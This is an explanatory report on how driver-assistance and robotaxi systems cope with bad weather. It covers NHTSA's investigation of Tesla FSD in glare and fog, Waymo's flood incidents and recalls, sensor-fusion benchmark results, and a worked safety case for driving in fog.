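Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets as well as highways, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. Since 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating what FSD does when its cameras no longer have a clear view.

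### From four crashes to nine

Companies in the United States must report certain crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four such reports, in which Teslas with FSD engaged crashed after entering an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash injured someone. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles.

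On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and lists six more incidents that may be related. For now the defect is only an allegation. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months and ends with NHTSA either closing the case or pushing for a recall.

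NHTSA also changed its description of the problem between the two stages. In 2024 it described a failure of the system's engineering controls "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. In 2026 it described a failure of the degradation detection system to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The agency alleges that FSD keeps driving in conditions where its cameras stop being useful, without telling the person who is supposed to take over. It does not treat the cameras' limits as a defect in themselves, since every camera has them.

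The case for caution concerns dense fog, dust and sun that overwhelms the camera. It leaves out conditions the car can handle itself, using wipers for ordinary rain, headlights for darkness, and a change of exposure for some bright lights.

### Why the driver has no time to act

The crashes that NHTSA reviewed followed roughly the same sequence. The car drove into glare or dust, and the camera images got much worse. The degradation detection system either did not detect this or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In further crashes mentioned in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

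A simple calculation shows how early a warning has to come. If a driver takes t seconds to react and then brakes with deceleration a, a car moving at speed v needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the driver takes 2 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The car needs 124 metres to stop, 60 while the driver reacts and 64 while braking. If the alert comes 2 seconds before the car would reach a stopped lorry, the lorry is 60 metres away, and the car hits it before the driver has touched the brake. An alert 5 seconds ahead would leave 150 metres, which is enough. To stop within 60 metres, the car would have to be going no faster than about 65 km/h.

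A driver who is looking at the road may see the lorry without any alert. But the car's behaviour may give no sign that the driver has to act. A perception model can remain confident when it is wrong, and FSD may keep its speed and lane as smoothly as before. NHTSA writes in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for intervening.

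In a 2024 update, Tesla also made the "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime, so a driver who isn't looking at the screen may miss it. Tesla may have had a good reason, for example if frequent false alarms had taught drivers to ignore the message. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' reactions.

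### What Tesla's update would have changed

Tesla introduced its degradation detection system when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. The fatal crash occurred on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began to develop an update to the detection system the next day. The timing suggests a connection, but NHTSA does not say the crash prompted the update. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

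Tesla analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update might have affected three of them if it had been installed at the time. Even for those three, the claim is weak, because an earlier alert might have prevented the crash, made it less severe or only changed what appeared on the screen. Tesla's analysis found no such effect for the other six. NHTSA is therefore concerned about the updated system as well as the original one.

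There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. A system that fails to notice glare may leave no record of glare to search for. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, says that Tesla submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes.

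The risk is hard to judge from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles. Calculating a crash rate for FSD in fog would require the distance that people have driven with FSD in fog, and a fair judgement would also require the rate for people driving the same cars themselves. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would help in estimating the distance driven with FSD but does not separate fog or glare from clear weather.

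### The information request of July 2026

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA makes 24 requests of Tesla, several of them for the measurements an outsider would need to judge FSD. Tesla must give the maximum distance at which FSD can detect an object, and the maximum at which it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. If Tesla has no such figures, it must provide comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ from performance in clear conditions.

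The agency also asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured area after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert it hands over control. With these times and the distances, engineers could do the stopping calculation above with real numbers. For each crash, Tesla is to report the speed at impact and the time between the last visibility alert and the collision.

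NHTSA also asks Tesla how many of the detection software's training and test images show fog, glare or dust, and how often the software raises false alarms or misses a real problem. It also asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, including the trade-offs Tesla made.

The letter quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that described FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. These statements matter for safety because they may influence whether a driver switches FSD off in fog.

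Request 4, which has attracted the most attention, concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" that Tesla gave NHTSA earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The agency asks for related emails, meeting notes and test records, and for an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.

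Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss. That is a guess, because we can't tell the document's findings from its title or from the request. It might equally be a proposal that other engineers refuted, or an account of a few unusual cases.

### The case in December 2026

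Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the changes to the software. The answers on detection distances and alert times were still due in August. As of early December, the investigation appears to be still open, and there is no known recall. Eighteen months from the investigation's upgrade would be September 2027.

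Much of what Tesla submits may never become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* of December 2024, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked material on FSD's capability in reduced visibility secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use it to improve their own technology. In August 2025 Tesla requested confidentiality for all of another response, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate aim, but it means that drivers cannot find out how far their cars can detect objects in fog.

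FSD V15 began to reach early-access users in November 2026. According to the announcement, as reproduced in 纯电星球News' *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍* (2026), it will control speed more naturally in bad weather and detect standing water better. Slower driving in fog would help because it shortens the stopping distance. But these changes concern how the car drives, while the alleged defect is in what the system detects and reports to the driver. Tesla also claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers but gives no baseline, as Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. Even with one, an average over all driving could improve a great deal while performance in glare stayed the same.

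### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Musk mainly argues that ordinary radar made Tesla's perception worse. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio once the cameras were good enough. If the radar indicates an obstacle and the cameras show an empty road, the software has to decide which sensor to rely on. A false echo from a bridge or a metal sign could make the car brake hard for no reason, and a car behind might hit it.

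He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be able to do the same. Tesla says it can improve the cameras. According to NHTSA, the company announced "direct photon-counting" in April 2025 and said it eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The agency has asked which cars have this feature and whether it would have helped in the nine crashes.

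Musk conceded in messages to Electrek's editor that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. He expected cameras alone to be safer than cameras with the radar then available. Electrek replies that high-resolution imaging radar is now widely available. If so, Musk's reasoning supports testing radar again.

The argument from human eyesight is weaker in fog than in clear weather, because people also crash in fog and careful drivers cope mainly by slowing down. Photon-counting may recover detail from a scene too bright for a conventional image, but it cannot recover light that fog or dust scatters before it reaches the lens.

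### What other sensors add

The best public evidence on this dispute comes from MUSES, a dataset of 2,500 scenes that Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues recorded in Switzerland in clear weather, fog, rain and snow, by day and by night. Their car carried an ordinary camera, a lidar, a radar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel and works across a much wider range of brightness than an ordinary camera.

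People labelled each camera image in two passes, as in ACDC, but in the second pass they could also consult lidar and event-camera data. After the second pass, they had labelled about 1.5 times as many objects as after the first. A person looking at one camera image thus identified only about two-thirds of the objects eventually labelled. This counts against the argument from human eyes, although a driver sees a moving scene rather than a single image.

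The task is panoptic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel and also separates individual objects, such as one pedestrian from the next. A predicted object counts as correct if its IoU with a real one is above 0.5. The score for a class, panoptic quality or PQ, is:

PQ = sum of the IoUs of correct objects / (correct + ½ false + ½ missed)

If a model finds six of ten pedestrians with an average IoU of 0.8, misses four and falsely detects two, its PQ is 4.8 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.53. Unlike mIoU, PQ gives a distant pedestrian the same weight as a nearby one.

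The table compares a camera-only network with two ways of combining sensors. In the first, Brödermann and colleagues gave each of the four sensors its own network and merged the results. The second, a later method called CAFuser, estimates the conditions and uses that estimate to adjust how it combines the sensors. All scores are PQ in percent.

| Method | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | All |
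|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 48.8 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 46.9 |
| Four sensors, simple merging | 55.3 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 53.6 |
| CAFuser | 61.4 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 59.7 |

The CAFuser scores come from *Adverse-to-the-eXtreme Panoptic Segmentation* (Wang, Peyratout and colleagues, 2026), which gives a higher camera-only score for snow, 45.1. Simple merging improved scores most at night, by about 10 points, and least in fog, by about 4. CAFuser improved the fog score by 11 points, so the extra sensors evidently held useful information that simple merging had missed.

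Wang and colleagues organised a public challenge on MUSES in 2026, and its results partly support Musk. Four teams reached the final. Two of them tried adding lidar or other sensors to the camera in simple ways, found that this did not help, and submitted camera-only models. The second-placed team combined the camera with lidar and scored 47.4 overall, barely above the camera-only baseline. In fog it scored 44.3, about two points below that baseline. The winners used all four sensors with an adapted version of CAFuser and scored 54.6.

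More sensors can therefore make perception worse if the software combines their data badly, as Musk says happened with Tesla's radar, but the best results came from software that combined the data well. The organisers caution that the teams' designs and pre-training also differed, so the results can't be attributed to the sensors alone. CAFuser estimates the conditions from the camera image, which could be a weakness when glare has ruined it.

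MUSES does not settle what would have happened in the nine crashes. It reports no separate results for glare or dust, and the researchers regularly wiped the windows in front of the cameras and lidar, which an ordinary driver cannot do while driving. PQ may also understate the value of radar because radar measurements are hard to match to individual pixels. Braking for a vehicle ahead requires detecting that something is there and how fast the gap is closing, and radar measures both directly.

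A second sensor could also help with the alleged defect. If radar tracks a vehicle 80 metres ahead and the cameras show nothing there, one of the two is wrong, and the car can slow down or alert the driver before determining which. A camera-only system has to detect that its images are poor using only those images.

### Fog also weakens lidar

Lidar helps less in fog than its use on robotaxis might suggest, because its light passes through the fog twice, on the way to the object and back. In the fog equation from the previous section, with a density of 0.02 per metre, 37% of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches a camera. If the fog weakens laser light about as much, only 14% of a pulse remains after the round trip. At 100 metres, the figures are 14% for the camera and 2% for lidar.

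Wang and colleagues note that the droplets also reflect some of the light back early, which can produce false points. In the fog scenes of MUSES, Brödermann and colleagues found that 43.4% of labelled objects had fewer than ten lidar returns and 22.3% had none. Some of these objects are small or far away and would return few pulses in clear air too. Even so, for more than one object in five, a car would have had no lidar data to make up for what its cameras missed.

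The case for lidar is stronger in sun glare and darkness, because lidar supplies its own light. Radar would help most in fog, but a recall could not easily add it to millions of cars built without it. In those cars, a remedy would more likely change when FSD slows down, warns the driver or refuses to engage.

### How much a supervising driver can excuse

Tesla does not confine FSD to good weather in its advertising. One post that NHTSA quotes says FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". Waymo, whose robotaxis have no driver to take over, restricts service in some weather. The supervising driver is thus the main reason to accept wider use of FSD, and that reason is sound, though limited. A driver who sees a fog bank ahead can switch the system off, slow down or leave the road, and many mistakes that would be dangerous in a driverless car are harmless if the driver corrects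 them in time.

Drivers and cameras tend to have trouble at the same moments, since fog and low sun impair both. But glare can also blind a camera while a driver with a sun visor still sees well, and then the driver has no reason to suspect a problem. An alert matters most in that situation, and NHTSA alleges that Tesla's system did not give one.

Drivers may also become less attentive as the system improves. Suppose FSD fails dangerously in one of every 1,000 encounters with glare, and an attentive driver catches 99 of 100 failures, so one encounter in 100,000 ends badly. If a better version fails half as often, but drivers relax and catch only 95 of 100 failures, one encounter in 40,000 ends badly, which is 2.5 times the original rate. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer has to measure the driver and the software together.

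In 2025 Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Tesla about a function that appeared to encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. She noted that Tesla's manuals require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive, and warned that the function could lead people to rely too much on the system. In December 2025 a user asked on X whether texting was now possible with FSD, and Musk replied that it was, depending on the surrounding traffic. A driver who is texting is a much weaker safeguard than the attentive driver the manuals require.

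Ordinary driver supervision therefore justifies using FSD in weather where its failures develop slowly or are easy to see from the driver's seat. For sudden glare or dust at highway speed, Tesla would have to show that its alerts give ordinary drivers enough time to react, even after an hour of supervising an uneventful drive. The July letter includes a request for any studies of how quickly FSD drivers react when they have to intervene, and for details of how Tesla recruited the participants. A study of the company's own test drivers, who expect failures, would be weak evidence of how quickly someone driving home into the evening sun would react.

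## Waymo's robotaxis on flooded roads

Unlike a Tesla, a Waymo robotaxi has no driver to take over, so in bad weather either the car has to handle the conditions by itself or Waymo has to keep it off the road. In 2026, floods in Texas, Georgia and California exposed weaknesses in both approaches.

### A detected flood in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the car detected water that was "potentially untraversable" and continued at reduced speed. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the car into a creek.

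The alleged defect in the Tesla case is in detection and warning, but in San Antonio the car detected the hazard in time to slow down and then responded wrongly. Better segmentation alone would not have prevented this. None of the 19 Cityscapes classes is for water, so a model with a perfect score on that benchmark would label a flooded lane as road. The planner needs an estimate of the water's depth, or at least a rule for what to do without one.

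Better perception in a wider sense might still have helped. The word "potentially" suggests that the software was uncertain whether the car could get through. Muddy water hides the surface beneath it, so a car has to infer the depth from other clues, such as the road's height on its map or how far the water reaches up a kerb. A reliable estimate of half a metre might have led the planner to stop. But such estimates will often be uncertain, so the planner also needs a safe response when they are.

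Slowing down was a poor compromise, because it helps in fog but does little to protect a car in deep water. Suppose a car weighs 2,000 kg and its underside measures 8 square metres. For every 10 cm the water rises above the underside, the car displaces 0.8 cubic metres of water, which supports 800 kg of its weight. If no water gets in, the car floats once the water is 25 cm above its underside, which is 40 cm deep for a car with 15 cm of ground clearance. The tyres lose most of their grip before the car floats, and a current can carry it away however slowly it was driving.

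The reason the software continued is not public. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes this to a decision system with no "hard-stop condition" for water, but Waymo left the field for the cause blank in its report. The recall concerns only higher-speed roads. The software may have continued because a car that stops in a fast lane risks being hit from behind, and most water on roads is harmless.

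The stopping rule for perception failures, with a threshold of 1/(1 + λ), also applies here. If driving into deep water is as bad as λ = 200 needless stops on a quiet street, the car should stop once the probability of deep water reaches about 0.5%. If a needless stop is ten times as bad on a fast road, λ falls to 20 and the threshold rises to almost 5%. When the probability is between these thresholds, a planner built this way would stop on the quiet street but drive through the same water on the fast road. This is only a guess at how Waymo's software works, but it shows how a reasonable concern about rear-end collisions could lead to the behaviour in the recall.

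Waymo knew about the hazard in general, since its world model could already generate flooded streets two months before the incident.

### A recall that narrowed where the cars could drive

Waymo restricted its cars' operation on the day of the incident. Four days later, its internal Safety Board reviewed the case and decided on a recall. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo reported that all of them had the defect, because the flaw was in the driving system rather than in a faulty part. Waymo owns all of these cars, so it did not have to write to owners or wait for them to visit a garage. Every car had the interim remedy by the end of 20 April.

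Waymo's remedy narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude more of the conditions in which a car is likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo did this through "weather-related operational controls" and map changes, but did not specify any thresholds or roads. A weather control might, for example, stop service in part of a city when an alert arrives, and a map change might remove a low-lying road from the cars' possible routes, but neither would change what a car does once it reaches the water.

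A company can impose this kind of restriction within hours by closing a road on its map, whereas teaching a car to judge floodwater could take months of data collection and testing. But nobody can observe in advance whether a particular road will flood, so Waymo has to predict it from signs such as rainfall, official alerts and the height of the road, each of which is sometimes misleading. For example, a storm drain blocked by leaves can flood a street in moderate rain, while the next street stays passable in a downpour.

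NHTSA accepted the notification, but in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency noted that the remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

### Atlanta flooded before the alert

The restrictions failed one month after they took effect. On the evening of 20 May, during severe storms, another empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded street in Midtown Atlanta and got stuck. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of the car in water almost up to its headlights.

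Waymo said the street had flooded before the National Weather Service, the US forecasting agency, issued any alert about possible flash flooding. The company uses these alerts to decide where and when its cars drive. If that account is right, the weather restriction may never have taken effect, because the alert it depended on came too late.

Waymo had applied the restrictions a month before the Atlanta incident, although The Next Web presents the incident as the failure of a software patch from less than two weeks earlier. Waymo's recall report describes limits on where and when the cars drive, not a new response to water. When the restrictions failed in Atlanta for lack of a signal, the car was still relying on its original response, in conditions that Waymo had meant to keep it out of. The incident therefore doesn't show that Waymo had tried to correct the driving and got it wrong.

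The recall may also have been too narrow. It concerns higher-speed roads, but the Midtown street may have had a low speed limit. If so, the cars could drive into floods on a wider range of streets than Waymo had described to NHTSA.

The missing alert explains the failure but is a weak excuse for it. Flash floods develop quickly, and forecasters who issue alerts for a large area cannot know when water will cover one street. There will always be streets that flood before an alert goes out, so a company that relies on alerts should expect to have cars on the road when that happens.

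### Pauses in five or six cities

By 21 May Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had been suspended since late April. Together these were five of the 11 US cities where the company had offered paid rides. Four days later Semafor reported suspensions in six cities but did not name them, so Waymo may have halted service in a sixth after the first reports.

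Waymo paused service in Atlanta after a car got stuck. In Dallas and Houston, it no longer waited for a flood or an alert. Quartz (2026) reports that it paused service there as a precaution because severe weather was forecast. Forecasters warned of possible flash flooding along the Gulf Coast of Texas and Louisiana over the holiday weekend that followed, according to Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*.

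Waymo gave no date for resuming service in the cities. It planned to watch the weather and the roads, and told reporters it was working on further software updates for flooded roads. It also paused freeway rides in four cities that week, but that was because of problems in construction zones.

### San Francisco on 18 November

An official alert had led Waymo to pause service in San Francisco the previous winter. *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (Small, 2025) reports that on Christmas Day 2025, Waymo told customers in its app that it had paused service because of a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service. According to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*, Waymo said the warning had come early that morning. Service was back by the next day.

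Waymo's cars did worse in the storm of 18 November 2026. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, describes a car that stopped at about 10:20 am in front of water spouting from manholes, in one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. Several Waymo cars had apparently stalled on the same street. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents, lists another disabled car at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

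The car on Oak Street stopped before the water, as the San Antonio car should have done. But it had not reached a minimal risk condition in any useful sense, because it was blocking traffic on a street that was still flooding. To reach one, it would have had to recognise the flood early enough to turn around, or at least to leave a passable lane free.

A passenger, Edward Frazer, posted from another car at about the same time. He had spent an hour and a half trying to get from North Beach to Mission Bay, and the car had pulled over more than ten times when it reached flooded streets. He could no longer reach Waymo's support staff and guessed that too many people were calling at once.

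If he was right, the flood had overloaded a safeguard that works well on ordinary days. Suppose 300 cars each need a five-minute call once every 20 hours of driving. That makes 15 calls an hour, which keep between one and two staff busy on average. If every car instead pulled over as often as Frazer's did, about once every nine minutes, and each stop needed a call, there would be 2,000 calls an hour, enough to keep 167 people busy. A company that plans its support staff for the average day will have too few in a storm, because the weather affects all its cars at once.

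Waymo's app announced a pause shortly after 11 am, about 40 minutes after the Oak Street video and more than two hours after Frazer's trip began. The pause covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) includes Waymo's more favourable account, that it had tracked the storm for hours and reduced its operations before stopping them entirely. That account can be consistent with the timeline. A smaller fleet probably meant fewer stuck cars, but some cars were still driving when the streets became impassable.

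Human drivers got stuck that morning too, and firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater at about 10:35 am. But a person in a stalled queue can reverse, follow a police officer's directions or move the car a few metres to let others pass, while a robotaxi without a working connection to support may do none of these.

### The pause before the next storm

Waymo had evidently resumed service within a few days, because on Sunday 22 November it announced another pause. This one began at 4 am on Monday, before the worst of the expected weather. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) quotes the company's reasons: severe rain forecasts, unusually high tides known as king tides, and official safety advice. Rainwater drains poorly from low streets at high tide.

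Waymo described the decision as proactive. Mayor Daniel Lurie thanked the company but said it had "agreed" to the pause, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026). His wording leaves open how much pressure the city applied. After what happened on Oak Street, both Waymo and the city had good reason to want the cars off the road.

Lurie told residents to use Monday for errands and holiday travel, since the tides would peak on Tuesday and Wednesday. The drawback of Waymo's early pause was that its cars were off the road on the day the city recommended for driving.

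Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines* that the pause was to continue indefinitely. As of early December, Waymo does not appear to have announced when service resumed or will resume.

### How to know in time that the limit has been crossed

A weather limit keeps cars out of floodwater only if the car or its operator learns early enough that the limit applies. The warning time needed depends on how long it takes to clear the roads. If a car needs 20 minutes to finish a trip and 25 minutes to reach a depot on higher ground, the warning has to come at least 45 minutes before the streets flood. With only 30 minutes' warning, some cars would still be on the way to the depot. In Atlanta, the streets flooded before the warning came.

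The table compares the signals Waymo could use. It also includes halting the whole fleet, which is a possible response to any of those signals. The entries are rough judgements based on these events, because Waymo does not appear to have published its warning times or false-alarm rates.

| Signal or response | Warning time | False alarms | Stranded cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Hours to days | Many, since most streets stay passable | Few, if the cars leave the roads in time |
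| Official alert | Hours to minutes, or none | Fewer, but an alert covers a wide area | Some, where water arrives before the alert |
| On-board detection | Usually seconds | Puddles may stop individual cars | Likely, unless the car can turn around |
| Halt of the whole fleet | That of the signal behind it | Each one affects every rider in the area | Few if the halt is early, many if it is late |

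Pausing service on forecasts rather than alerts mostly means accepting more needless pauses to avoid stranding cars. Suppose a city has 30 days a year with a forecast of heavy rain, and streets flood on six of them. A company that pauses on every forecast avoids all six floods but needlessly loses 24 days of service. Now suppose the authorities issue alerts on eight days, five of which bring floods, but only three of those five alerts come early enough to clear the roads. A company that waits for alerts needlessly loses only three days, but it has cars on the road during three of the six floods. Switching from alerts to forecasts would protect the fleet on three more flood days but add 21 needless pauses, or seven for each extra day of protection.

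Partial measures can reduce this trade-off. When the forecast is bad, a company could run fewer cars, keep them on higher ground and accept only short trips, so that the cars could leave the roads within 15 minutes instead of 45. An alert 20 minutes before the flood would then be early enough. Waymo reduced its fleet on 18 November, but did not say in its public account whether it also shortened trips or avoided low streets.

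On-board detection gives the least warning, but it measures conditions where the car is. Waymo has worked on this for years. *What's in the forecast* describes how Waymo's cars use their sensors, including the raindrops on the sensor windows, to estimate the type and intensity of the weather. Official weather stations are often at airports or on hills, and the weather at San Francisco's airport can differ greatly from the weather in the Sunset district. Waymo combined measurements from many cars to map coastal fog as it moves through the city. The cars also detected drizzle that the local weather radar missed.

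Such measurements work well for a limit on fog or rainfall, because the car measures the quantity being limited. If the limit is a visibility of 100 metres and the estimate falls from 300 to 150, the car still has some time to leave the area. They are less suited to flooding, because the amount of rain falling on the car does not determine how much water lies in an underpass a kilometre ahead. Waymo's article does not cover standing water.

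Waymo's cars can still get some warning of floods if they share what they detect. Suppose a Waymo car uses a certain underpass every ten minutes. The first car to find water there has only seconds to react, but the company can close the underpass on its map before the next car arrives. This works less well when many streets flood within minutes of each other. The reports of several stalled cars on Oak Street suggest that, on 18 November, such warnings either did not reach the other cars or came too late for them to get out.

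A plan to halt the whole fleet also needs to specify whether cars stop taking new rides and return to a depot or stop where they are. The Next Web mentions an outage in the Chinese city of Wuhan in April 2026, when more than a hundred Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of traffic. That outage was unrelated to rain, but an operator that waits until streets are impassable before halting its fleet may also leave cars stranded in traffic.

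### Waymo, its critics and the missing final remedy

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, defended the pauses in May as "the responsible and right thing to do" in the short term. In TTNews he added that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather, because the rest of the world has to. He expected Waymo to need more training, simulation and data, and thought collecting the data would probably take a lot of driving with people supervising or at the wheel.

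The Next Web is harsher. It calls Waymo's overall crash record strong, but argues that floods are ordinary weather and that a service that stops for heavy rain in Atlanta or San Antonio has not earned the trust it needs to expand. It blames Waymo's design, which is based on detailed maps and hand-written rules, and contrasts it with that of Wayve, a British company whose software learns from driving data.

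The point about ordinary weather is sound, since Waymo had to pause service in several cities within one year. The argument about design is weaker. A system that learns from examples still needs examples of floods, which are as rare in Wayve's recordings as in anyone's unless the company looks for them. Waymo's software also relies heavily on machine learning. A written rule to stop before water of unknown depth might well have kept the car in San Antonio out of the creek.

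As of early December 2026, Waymo does not appear to have announced a final remedy for the flood recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars for two unrelated faults: entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Flood protection still seems to depend largely on when Waymo decides to suspend service.

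A final remedy would have to correct both the San Antonio response and the Oak Street one. Waymo could test this on a closed track by flooding a lane to different depths, sending cars towards it at 40 mph and at city speeds, and recording how far from the water each car stops. It would also have to record where each car goes next, with other vehicles behind it and no connection to support staff. If the cars always stopped in time but never left the lane, the remedy would have corrected only the San Antonio response.

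## The safety case: arguing that a car may drive in a given weather

A track test like this would produce stopping distances, but someone at the company would still have to decide whether those distances justify sending cars out in a storm. Developers can set out the reasons for such a decision in a safety case. A safety case applies to a stated environment, so one written for dry roads in daylight does not cover fog.

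### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car recognises a pedestrian 60 metres ahead in fog". Evidence is a test result, a measurement or an analysis. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and mistakes in it are easy to overlook. Suppose a car recognised the pedestrian in all 500 runs in a simulator. The result supports the claim only if the simulated fog hides people as well as real fog does, so the developer also needs an argument, with its own evidence, that it does.

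Developers split a broad claim into narrower ones until each is small enough to test. *Risk Management Core* (2023) distinguishes a primary argument from a confidence argument. The primary argument uses the results of the safety work to support the claim that the risk is below an unreasonable level, and the confidence argument gives reasons to trust the primary one. For example, a miss rate in fog is part of the primary argument, while proof that the fog on the test track had the stated density is part of the confidence argument.

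Guidance from the University of York starts with the operating context. The developer defines what the system can do, then defines and checks a model of its operating domain, and then defines and checks the scenarios it will meet there. For fog, this means agreeing on a visibility, a way to measure it and a speed before discussing cameras.

### A worked example for fog

The safety case for an imaginary robotaxi might include the claim "the car is acceptably safe in fog with visibility above 150 metres". "The car" has to mean one specific set of sensors and one version of the software. "Acceptably safe" could mean that the car causes no more harm than a careful person driving in the same fog.

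Suppose the robotaxi drives at no more than 20 metres per second (72 km/h) in fog, reacts within half a second and can decelerate at 5 metres per second squared on a damp road. At top speed, it needs 10 metres to react and 40 to brake. With a margin of 10 metres, it must recognise a pedestrian 60 metres ahead. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, a pedestrian at that distance has 30% of the contrast they would have in clear air.

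The table splits the claim into four sub-claims. Safety engineers call a doubt that would invalidate a claim a defeater.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: the car recognises pedestrians at 60 metres | Track runs with dummies in measured fog, and labelled recordings of real fog | The test fog was thinner than stated, or all tests took place by day |
| Degradation detection: the car notices when visibility is about to fall below 150 metres | The car's estimates compared with a roadside visibility meter | The estimates are too high at night or in patchy fog |
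| Response: the car slows in time and stops clear of traffic | Track tests with vehicles behind, and records of real stops | Some permitted roads have no shoulder to stop on |
| Exposure: the cars seldom meet fog below the limit | Weather records and logs from the fleet | The weather station is at an airport, but the fog forms in a valley |

For perception, the developer needs the miss rate at each distance. A detector that finds 99% of the pedestrians in a fog test may still miss half of those at 60 metres if most were closer.

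The car's response to poor visibility has to allow for errors in its visibility estimate. If the estimate can be 20% too high, 150 metres may mean a true visibility of 125. A car that needs to respond when true visibility falls to 150 metres should therefore start at an estimate of 180. The estimate also takes time. If it lags by five seconds, a car at full speed will be 100 metres inside a dense fog bank before it reacts.

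The response must keep the car safe until it has stopped. If visibility drops to 75 metres and the car still needs 30% of the clear-air contrast to recognise a person, it can do so only within 30 metres. It then has to slow to about 43 km/h to keep its margin while it looks for a place to stop.

Exposure determines how much the other weaknesses matter. Suppose the fleet drives 5,000 miles a year in fog thicker than the limit allows, because the fog thickened before the cars could leave the road. If a pedestrian is in a car's path once every 1,000 miles, that makes five encounters a year. Suppose also that perception misses one pedestrian in ten in such fog, that degradation detection fails one time in twenty, and that a car that detects the fog always slows enough to avoid a collision. If the two failures are independent, the fleet would hit 5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.025 pedestrians a year, or one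 every 40 years on average.

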